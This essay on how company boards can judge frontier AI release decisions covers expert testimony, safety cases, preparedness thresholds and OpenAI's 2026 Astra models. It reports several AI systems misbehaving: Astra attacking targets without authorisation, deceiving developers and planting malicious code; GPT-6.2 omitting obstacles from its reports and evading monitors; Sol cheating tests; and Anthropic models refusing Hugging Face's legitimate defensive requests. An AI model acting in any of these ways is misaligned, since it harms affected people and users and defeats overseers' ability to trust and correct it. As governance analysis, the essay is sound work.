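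Pachocki's essay followed on 6 September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared safety requirements. Until that happens, he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common.

Amodei published his own essay a few days later. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that he asked developers to leave enough time between major advances to evaluate each new model properly, but didn't ask them to halt. Musk, who heads xAI, and Altman both agreed. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. That promise is more useful than the general agreement because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

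Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Companies in this position need somebody to enforce an agreement. But if each company would prefer to wait as long as the others waited, they may only need a reliable way to check on one another. The companies' public statements fit this second case better, but a company that intended to break an agreement could say the same things.

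OpenAI has shown that a company can pause briefly on its own. It stopped some of its development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It still released Astra in September. Two weeks is too short to show what a company would lose in a six-month pause. Safeguards also use resources for as long as they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

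In November, Altman promoted a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, Mills reported. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a company post signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the post's proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability limits. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rival companies could calculate it on the same documents. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the limits would also need other tests, as OpenAI accepts.

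The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what a company would have to do to pass it. As of early December 2026, the companies had publicly agreed that they should slow down but hadn't announced a common limit or anyone to enforce it. Competition law may be one obstacle, since regulators can treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining joint action by the labs with government measures that would make monitoring and coordination easier.

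Until there is an agreement, a board can promise to delay a release if named competitors also delay and all of the companies let the same evaluators check them. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is one such commitment, but it takes effect only once Anthropic has strong evidence that they are already careful. If every company adopted that rule, each could wait for the others to go first.

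## How directors can judge experts they cannot check

Evaluators who compare rival companies would report to boards whose members mostly can't check their work. A board has the same problem with its own staff, and with outside critics who contradict the staff. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. Goldman's novice has no time to become an expert and can't rely on their own opinion of the subject. The novice might still consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. This evidence is harder to use when the experts disagree about something that has never happened.

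### What a novice can use

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. Few people can check in advance an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it.

A board can't score experts on their forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, because a year without one doesn't show which expert was right. It can still score them on smaller questions, such as how a model will do on a test that nobody has run yet. Suppose an expert makes 20 unrelated forecasts, is 90 per cent sure of each, and gets only 12 right. Someone whose confidence was justified would do that badly less than once in a thousand times. A bad score is a reason to distrust an expert, though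 a good one doesn't prove good judgement about catastrophes.

A novice can seldom fully follow an expert's argument, but can watch how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This test also works for new dangers. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can show both. A board has a bigger problem, because usually nobody has prepared the case against the release.

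Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. If expert X says that a product is safe, the odds that it is safe should rise by a factor of

P(X says "safe" | safe) / P(X says "safe" | dangerous).

Suppose an expert, X, is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the technology is safe or unsafe. X's opinion then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a director who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident in it. If a second, equally reliable expert, Y, independently reaches the same view, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if Y would have repeated X's opinion whether or not it was correct, Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would agree 95 per cent of the time when X is right and 70 per cent when X is wrong, the director's confidence rises only to about 84 per cent. Similarly, agreement among ten engineers who all read the same test report may be little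 stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a physicist who can't check a colleague's calculation but is good at choosing which colleagues to trust. The physicist's agreement is then some evidence about the colleague. Even so, a board should find out how each expert reached their opinion before it counts how many agree.

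Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the institution that awards them is confirming that someone has mastered what it considers basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder knows how to train a model, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since no university has a record of successfully teaching people to do that.

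An expert's interests are easier to discover, and they matter just as much when the danger is new. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies funded research on their more promising drugs. Interests help a novice choose between two experts only when one has more at stake. At an AI company, an engineer who favours a release may own as many shares as one who opposes it. A whole field can also share a bias, for example if its funding depends on public enthusiasm, and agreement among its experts is then weaker evidence that they are right.

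A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement in this way. That doubt may be right about somebody reading the news, or about a juror, who can't look up a witness's record. But directors can delay the vote, order staff to answer questions, and pay somebody to argue the other side.

### The collider reviews

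Physicists have had to reassure the public about a catastrophe that had never happened. Most of this account comes from *The Black Hole Case* (2009) by the law professor Eric Johnson, who criticizes how the physicists did this.

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. A reader asked *Scientific American* whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical specks of an unusual kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet might convert the whole Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster implausible, but the press took an interest, and the laboratory's director asked him and three other physicists for a report. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also wrote a paper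 on the risk.

The physicists relied heavily on the fact that cosmic rays, which are fast particles, have collided with the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The CERN theorists concluded that the collider was safe to run "for 500 million years".

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, showed in a 2004 paper that this conclusion misread the calculation. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year means an average wait of 500 million years before the disaster. The chance of disaster is one in 50 million in the first ten years, but about 63 per cent over 500 million years. A bound like that can justify a short run but gives no reassurance about a very long one. The Brookhaven panel had written that the CERN result was 100 million times better than safety required. Kent pointed out that, by that standard, a collider that would probably destroy the Earth after five years would also count as safe.

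Under one set of assumptions, the Brookhaven panel put its own upper bound on the risk at one in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 1.2 million expected deaths. The true risk could have been zero, but few people outside physics would have found the bound comforting. After Kent raised the problem, the panel tightened the bound to one in 50,000 and stopped saying how much risk was acceptable.

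That was the right correction, because physicists can estimate how large the risk might be but have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. Kent recommended agreeing on an acceptable level of risk beforehand and including experts with no stake in the experiment in the debate. A board can set the acceptable level itself, before it sees any results.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised the black hole question again, and the physicists' answer kept changing. In 1999 they said no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 CERN's reviewers concluded that any such black hole would evaporate. The next year William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory of evaporation, co-wrote a paper describing whether black holes evaporate as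 an open question. He also said, however, that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

Giddings and Mangano then looked for an argument that didn't depend on evaporation, and found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, particles meet nearly head-on, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. In 2008 they filled the gap with an argument about very dense stars, which would stop even a fast black hole. That argument depends on eight white dwarfs, and Johnson notes that the cited observations of five of them came from a single paper.

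Johnson takes this history as a sign that the theory was changing too fast to support a claim of no risk. A defender of CERN could reply that the conclusion survived every challenge, and that Giddings and Mangano published a weakness in the case they were trying to strengthen. Both points are reasonable. When a new safety argument replaces a failed one, a director should ask what result would have changed the conclusion, because a conclusion that no result could change doesn't depend on the argument given for it.

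### Examining the evaluators

Opponents of the collider sued, but no court ruled on the science. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010), CERN has immunity from legal action in its member states, and a court in Hawaii found that it had no jurisdiction. Johnson asked what a judge could do if a court did hear the case and the judge didn't understand the physics. He proposed that the judge examine the physicists and how they worked.

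The judge would consider whether the underlying theory was new or disputed, and how often work of this kind contains mistakes. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments addresses the same concern. The judge would also look for personal interests in the result and for pressures that could make honest people overlook a danger. Accident investigators already do some of this. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged the heat shield.

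Johnson questions the independence of the group that assessed the safety of CERN's collider. All five members came from CERN's own theory division, and they relied on the paper by Mangano, who was one of the five, and Giddings, who later took up a visiting post at CERN. Johnson points out that it would be a scandal if a drug company sold a medicine on the word of such a panel. He also describes a CERN physicist who asked an audience of colleagues to raise their hands if they believed that microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. The joke proves little, but it might have discouraged a physicist with doubts from raising a hand.

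A judge who applied this approach strictly would stop almost every large project, because almost all of them have deadlines, sunk costs and a close-knit team that wants the project to succeed. Johnson accepts that unlimited scepticism would undermine all of science, and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. He nevertheless argues in his later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, that courts can and must evaluate such risks, partly because people can shield an experiment from challenge by how they frame the question.

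A board should therefore ask questions that a careful company would answer differently from a careless one.

| What to examine | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How often has the company replaced its main safety argument, and why? | Each time the old one failed, and the conclusion never changed |
| Mistakes | What errors did other people find in the last assessment? | None, because nobody else checked it |
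| Culture | Who argued against the release, and what happened to them? | Nobody did |
| Interests | What would the authors lose if the board refused? | Their bonuses depend on the launch |

Directors should ask junior staff as well as executives the question about culture, and ask it in private. They can also use two teams, as suggested by the physicist Francesco Calogero, whom Johnson cites. One team assesses the danger as objectively as it can, while the other tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. This gives the board the two-sided argument that Goldman's novice needs.

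Bad answers make the assessment weak evidence of safety, because the experts who wrote it might have called the product safe even if it wasn't. But such answers are not evidence that the product is dangerous.

### How a safety case works

Companies in several dangerous industries have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case lets directors examine the experts' reasoning as well as the experts themselves.

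A safety case starts with a broad claim, for instance that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company claims that it can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. To do so, the company has to monitor incidents, revise its safety case and carry out an emergency shutdown. Even if each step is quick, delays between them could take the total past seven days, so the company must also claim that there are no delays. Its evidence for the shutdown is a successful drill, which is only useful if the drill resembles a real emergency.

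Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the case a defeater. It may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. In this example, one defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. Another part of the example argues that no AI-assisted attack will cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, because no new kind of attack ever has. A director can ask why AI-assisted attacks should resemble past ones without knowing anything about computing.

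Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. The people writing the case first build the argument that the system is safe and check its logic. Then they, and preferably outsiders too, look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, they list the doubts that remain and assess whether each is small enough to accept.

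The method treats evidence much as Goldman treats experts. A test result supports a claim of safety only if a dangerous system would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 80 per cent of the time. A director who was 90 per cent confident before the test that the system was safe should be only about 91 per cent confident after a pass. A slide that reports the pass and "over 90 per cent confidence" would be accurate, but the director had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

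Assessors using Assurance 2.0 can also express their confidence in the whole case as a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the method to a seven-part fragment of a case and found that 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. If a full case had 70 independent parts, all necessary, 99.3 per cent confidence in each would give only about 61 per cent overall. Separate arguments for the same claim, like those for the collider, can raise the figure.

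These probabilities are not reliable enough for a board to use as a pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using them only for comparisons, such as finding which part of a case most needs work. Barrett and colleagues report a study in which only one of 19 safety practitioners had a positive opinion of putting numbers on confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried having a panel of language models supply the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but also reproduces any mistake the models share.

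For executives with little technical background, the paper recommends showing confidence visually rather than in text where possible. A board could ask for a one-page diagram of the argument with its weakest parts marked, along with a list of the remaining doubts. The list matters more than any overall percentage because directors can vote on whether to accept each doubt.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

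In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what six outsiders found when they applied Assurance 2.0 to the safety case.

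The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether the case covered just the model or also the tools and memory that users might connect to it. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether anybody had used the document to decide on a release. A board can find gaps like these without technical knowledge by asking what the case covers, who will use the system and which decision the case supports.

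The reviewers also tested DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind had supported with little more than a short paragraph. They found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary controls can fail badly. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

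In their review, they tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the authors' tendency to look for confirmation. They recommend that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, and work alone before conferring, so that they don't all overlook the same things. They also wrote short opposing cases, including one arguing that no amount of product testing is enough without evidence about how the company works.

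The review took about four person-months, with each reviewer working roughly a day a week for three months. Six people working full time could put in the same hours in under three weeks, though a company that wants time to respond to the findings needs to start earlier. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and spent part of their time reconstructing information it could have given them. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

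Goldman's questions apply to these reviewers too. Bloomfield helped create the method that the review recommends, which gives him an interest in finding it useful. The reviewers also judged the document by the standards of a release decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They call the document unusually explicit, which also made it easier to criticise. A board that compares companies by the number of published faults would therefore penalise the ones that publish most.

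### The Personal Understanding Statement

A good safety case is little use to a director who doesn't understand it. Companies can now have AI write much of the document, so its existence no longer shows that anybody understands the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever makes the decision also write a Personal Understanding Statement. In it, they claim to understand enough to make this particular decision, and give evidence.

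The statement covers four objects of understanding:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument that the system is safe and the evidence for it;
- the system in context, meaning what the company will deploy and where;
- the decision itself, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong;
- the choice of frame, meaning why the board is making this decision instead of another.

A director can understand the first three perfectly and still choose the wrong frame. For example, a board might study whether to release a model to everyone when it should have been considering a limited release.

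For each object, the decision-maker has to show that they can do five things: reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the argument in their own words, predict what would happen to it if something changed, challenge it with plausible objections, and revise it to fit a different decision. For instance, a director who understands how a company monitors its model should be able to say whether the case would still hold if the monitor caught half as much misbehaviour as the engineers believe. The paper suggests testing this with exercises such as defending the case without help from an AI, or finding the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

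Nobody can understand every part directly, so the statement also lets a director rely on someone else's understanding of a part, provided the director knows what that part does in the argument and says why the other person deserves trust. "The head of safety assured us" would not be enough. A better reason would be that an outside team with no stake in the launch repeated the test and got the same result. Company law may protect directors who rely on experts, but that protection is not evidence that the experts are right.

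The director keeps a register of what they still don't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the point and whether the decision depends on understanding it. For example, a director doesn't need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something they don't understand, they have to learn it, justify deferring to somebody, or decline to decide. The statement should also record any unease, even if the director can't yet explain it, as a prompt to look for awkward facts that someone has left out.

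Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on two examples. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted a Gemini coding agent to write the robots' software. The team hoped to build on DeepMind's safety case, but that case relied on Google's oversight. It also addressed harms that the earlier reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

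The team concluded that it couldn't justify the deployment as first proposed. It added controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence. When it compared its case with guidance on human insiders, the team also found dangers it had missed, such as an AI that helps a malicious employee. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the case themselves.

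In the second trial, the researchers sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that they could still set out the argument's assumptions and identify the less justified ones, but the argument had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because there was no specific system to measure.

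Neither trial showed that the statement leads to better decisions. The team designed the tests of understanding, but nobody took them. RobotCorp had no real executives with a stake in a launch, and its new controls had produced no evidence to examine. The team also never got as far as assessing residual risk and overall confidence.

The paper leaves open how much a chief executive should have to understand, and how to justify a long chain of deference. A board may defer to the chief executive, who defers to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If each of these four links has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing on an accurate picture, the board has about a 66 per cent chance of receiving one. Directors can shorten the chain by questioning the engineers themselves.

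A company could test the statement fairly cheaply by giving two groups of directors the safety case for an earlier release, with a serious flaw planted in it, and asking only one group to write statements before voting. If the group that wrote statements found the flaw no more often than the other, the statement would only add paperwork, and it might make directors overconfident.

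## Release rules written in advance

A director can understand a safety case well and still judge it too leniently in the week of a launch. By then the company has paid to train the model and told customers what to expect, and a competitor may have just released something better. Some companies therefore decide months or years earlier which test results would stop a release or require stronger safeguards.

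OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not. Its developer conference was the next day, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. A board that waits until such a day to decide what counts as safe enough will hear mostly from people with reasons to want a low standard. If the board set the rule a year earlier, those people have to argue openly for changing it.

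Writing the rule early also tells engineers which safeguards a more capable model will require while they still have time to build them, which may take months. Outsiders need to have seen the original rule to notice if a company later weakens it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents as older industries did, since some of the possible harms are irreversible.

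People who write a release rule in advance know less about the technology than those who will apply it. They may require a safeguard that turns out to be useless, or overlook the danger that actually appears. A company needs to be able to correct such mistakes, but if it can change the rule, it can also drop it when it becomes expensive, as critics accused Anthropic of doing in February 2026. A voluntary rule therefore constrains a company only to the extent that breaking or changing it would be embarrassing.

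### From threshold to decision

Under most of these rules, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies this to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

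Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if it can write working programs that exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out which level a model has reached. It chooses in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold, and experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get better performance from the model.

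Staff then list the ways the model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard has to work. At the High level, the safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by the board's safety committee.

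The vaguest step is the standard for the safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain, and other companies are little better. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, and a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure only what companies had written by 2025. A company may be more careful than its documents, but its directors can't hold executives to a limit that isn't written down.

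### When a company cannot rule it out

Test results are often unclear, so a rule also has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a score of 70 on some test marks the dangerous level, and a model scores 60 with a margin of error of 15, so its true score could be anywhere from 45 to 75. A rule that requires safeguards only when the company has shown that a model is dangerous would not require them for this model, but a rule that requires safeguards unless the company can rule the danger out would.

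The two rules also give companies different incentives for testing. Under the second, the company could avoid the safeguards by running a more precise test. With a margin of 5, the model's true ability would be at most 65, low enough to rule out the danger. Under the first, a company benefits from imprecise tests, because with a margin of 15 no model needs safeguards until it scores above 85.

Anthropic used the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. The threshold for ASL-3 was that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added filters for dangerous requests and answers about such weapons, and tightened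 security around the model's weights.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It similarly treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies released their products with safeguards they considered adequate, so being unable to rule out the danger led to extra work and some annoyed users rather than a cancelled launch. In this form, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model without the safeguards. Someone still has to show that the safeguards work, and the company itself judges whether they do.

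The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Once models pass nearly every test for the High level, no company can rule that level out for any new model, so that finding no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from its less dangerous predecessor. Companies then depend on the next threshold up, about which they have usually written much less.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

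OpenAI reached that next threshold in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

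This was in addition to the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work with Astra were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

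OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the restart was a decision about later models as well as a sign of confidence in the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

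The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

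OpenAI's safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with a model that attacks without anyone asking it to. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one in eight would succeed. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and on monitoring suspicious accounts. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

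OpenAI runs automated monitors on the model's reasoning and actions to guard against unauthorised attacks by the model, and these monitors can stop a task. Inside the company, the most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that each Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and that only some staff get access at first.

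OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved well. It gave both models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and to acknowledge that the absence of failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

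Outside results soon supported that warning. According to Jackson, AISI reported on 28 September that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but AISI's findings make that claim a much less reassuring reason for release.

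The safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, but the models refused because the requests looked like hacking. According to Forlini, Hugging Face had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

### Safeguards written after the alarm

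The main criticism of OpenAI's process is about when it wrote its safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to add one before any of its models reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI designated Astra without having added the standard, and described the measures for Astra as "improvised at the moment of need".

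Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on how one reads it. It stopped some work with Astra and continued the rest, which looks like less than a halt. In its defence, OpenAI had only a suspicion on 7 August, and it had publicly described its safeguards by the time it made a formal finding on 1 September. But if the duty to halt begins with the formal finding, a company can avoid ever halting by postponing the finding until its safeguards are ready. A board could close this gap by making suspicion the trigger and setting a deadline for staff to confirm it or rule it out.

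A standard written in August could take account of what OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face break-in in July, which a standard from 2025 might have missed. But OpenAI was writing the standard, building the safeguards and deciding whether they were good enough, all within a month and with a finished product waiting. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it chose the standard because it was right or because it could be met by September, and companies write rules in advance largely to avoid that doubt.

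OpenAI has since started to write more down. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and was still preparing a framework for them.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 and chosen a much narrower release. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access only to a few dozen organisations, many of them responsible for important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it released a safer version more widely. Even then, Axios reported, Anthropic's head of product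 management, Dianne Penn, called the company "deliberately more conservative" than usual.

The wait for that version gave the organisations Anthropic chose a head start of about two months. Companies outside the group had no such help. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so executives chose it on their own judgement.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September was stricter still. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown a high level of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Jackson thought this was probably not the whole story, partly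 because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

These reasons are about how the model behaves, while OpenAI's thresholds are about what a model can do. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the highest cyber threshold, but withheld that model's successor for bad behaviour. The framework does allow for this, because one way OpenAI can show that a dangerous model is safe enough is by finding minimal signs of deception. But in Jackson's account, Jain didn't say what score would have been good enough.

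OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model, the version before the later stages of training, for future versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for the next Astra model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the results. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

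Leaving out known obstacles is a mild form of deception, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 for being deceptive. GPT-6.2 may well be much less deceptive than GPT-6.1, but the card mainly compares it with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published no limit on how much deception it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem or accepted more of it. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and argues that similar scores are a bad sign, because newer models make the tests more misleading.

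Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but he sees a larger problem in the fact that the company was the one deciding. He argues that governments should assess such models, because a private company has strong financial reasons to release them and its rivals may be less careful.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn these voluntary rules into legal duties, though the companies still write most of the content. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance in some other way.

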